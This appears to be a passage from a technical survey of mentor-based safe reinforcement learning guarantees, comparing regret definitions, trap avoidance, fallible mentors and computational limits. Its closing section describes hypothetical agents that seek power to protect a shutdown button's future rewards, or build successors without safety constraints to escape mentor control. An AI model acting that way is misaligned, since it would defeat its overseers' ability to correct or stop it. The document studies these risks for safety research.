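A larger $L$ also loosens the performance bound, which grows at least as fast as $L^2$. To cover events of 20 bits, $L$ must be about a million even if $C$ is zero. With a single mentor, $L$ of a million and $w = 2^{-100}$, the bound on the sum of squared gaps exceeds $T$, the largest value that sum can take, until about $10^{43}$ steps. The theorem shows that caution and learning are compatible in principle, but its bound is too loose to predict how well the agent would do in any realistic run.

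### From the start or from the current situation

These guarantees don't all measure the shortfall in the same way. One method runs the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[r_t^{\text{mentor}} - r_t^{\text{learner}}\right]$$

The other asks at every step how well the mentor would do if it took over from the learner's current history $h_t$:

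$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{mentor}}(h_t) - V^{\text{learner}}(h_t)\right]$$

Suppose the learner enters a trap at the first of 1,000 steps and earns nothing, while the mentor would have earned 1 at every step. The regret is 1,000 if the learner is compared with a mentor who acts from the start. If the mentor instead takes over from the learner's current history at each step, the total regret is only 1, because the mentor couldn't escape from the trap either and the gap is zero after the first step. The average regret then falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so a learner can satisfy the second type of guarantee while permanently trapped.

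The second type can also be stricter. If the learner reaches a position where the mentor would earn 0.9 per step, but the learner earns only 0.6, the second type shows a gap of 0.3 per step. A comparison from the start would show no regret if the mentor never reached that position and earned only 0.5 per step.

| | Compared with | Judged from | Shortfall | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Best policy | Start | $m^{3/4}$ | $m^{1/4}$ steps |
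| Cohen and Hutter | One mentor | Current history | Falls to zero, no rate | Probability falls to zero, no rate |
| Plaut and colleagues | One mentor | Start | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ requests |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Best of several mentors | Current history | $T^{2/3}\ln T$ for the squared gaps | $T^{2/3}\ln T$ steps |

Kosoy's regret bound and that of Plaut and colleagues already cover traps, since a learner that often entered them couldn't meet either bound. The other two performance theorems do not cover traps, so the agents they describe need their separate theorems about unprecedented events. An operator who reads only that an agent "matches its mentor" should check which comparison the claim uses.

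### Harm that the reward leaves out

Regret relative to a mentor, like a floor on value, doesn't measure harm that the reward leaves out. If a learner runs a factory and its reward counts only the goods shipped, poisoning a river doesn't even count as a trap, and the learner could do it without any regret relative to a mentor who never would.

The learner of Plaut and colleagues never sees a reward, which gives it an unusual advantage here. It behaves the same way whatever the reward is, and its regret bound applies to every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that subtracts points for pollution, even if nobody has written that function down. The learner's total pollution can therefore exceed the mentor's by no more than the bound. However, the learner can't use rewards to improve on the mentor.

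The precedent theorems also apply whether or not the reward records the harm, but they cover only new events with a short enough description. Suppose a mentor skips a safety inspection on one day in a hundred, and the agent finds that skipping it saves money. A precedent exists, so after enough occurrences the theorems do not prevent the agent from skipping the inspection every day. With a KL penalty, skipping it every day would at least add about 4.6 nats a day to the penalized divergence from the mentor.

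Blocking new events also blocks good ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may never achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification can establish the mentors' safety.

### Mentors who make mistakes

The safety arguments need mentors who avoid disasters, which is a weaker requirement than that they recognize them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated, yet might not notice the danger while watching a machine do it. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of relying on a supervisor to intervene.

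But the mentors have to avoid disasters very reliably. Kosoy's check treats any action the mentor might take as safe, however rare. If a mentor makes a fatal error once in 10,000 actions and acts 32,000 times, it has only about a 4% chance of avoiding one. A fatal error may not even count as regret, because the same mentor acting alone for a million steps would almost certainly have made one too.

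A mentor's good record is also weak evidence about situations that the mentor would never have entered. A driver who has always stayed below 100 kilometers per hour may be a poor choice to take over at 200. SOOPER, which returns control to a cautious prior policy, relies on a similar assumption, that this policy can take over safely in states that only exploration reaches. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of everyone else's earlier actions, and they say that researchers need to study whether mentors can avoid bad events under those conditions.

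### Supervision, computation and successors

None of these regret bounds includes the mentor's time. Plaut and colleagues treat requests for help as a separate objective because it is unclear how to weigh them against reward. They consider occasional requests practical where people already work alongside the machine, as when a human surgeon oversees an automated one. But if a learner asks for help in half of its million steps, the operator may save little by using it.

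The required calculations are another obstacle. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it has to cover a whole class of policies and measure the similarity between states perfectly. They compare the second requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is a major unsolved problem. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable in general, but expect it to benefit from any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning.

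No computer program can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may succeed partly because they approximate the same kind of reasoning, so existing methods might be adaptable, and they call for experiments. But the approximation would have to preserve very small probabilities, because the safety theorem requires that the agent never assign zero probability to the hypothesis that an unprecedented event leads to disaster. A network trained on ordinary data might do so.

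A mentor who takes control may also be too late if the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with an agent that has a working shutdown button but plans as if the button did nothing. That agent has no direct reason to protect the button. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent if it didn't, it may seek power to protect its future rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen expect the handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own loss of confidence triggers the handover to the mentor. But they leave the successor problem unsolved. Their safety theorem would prevent the agent from building such a successor only if a short program could recognize the act and no mentor had done it before.
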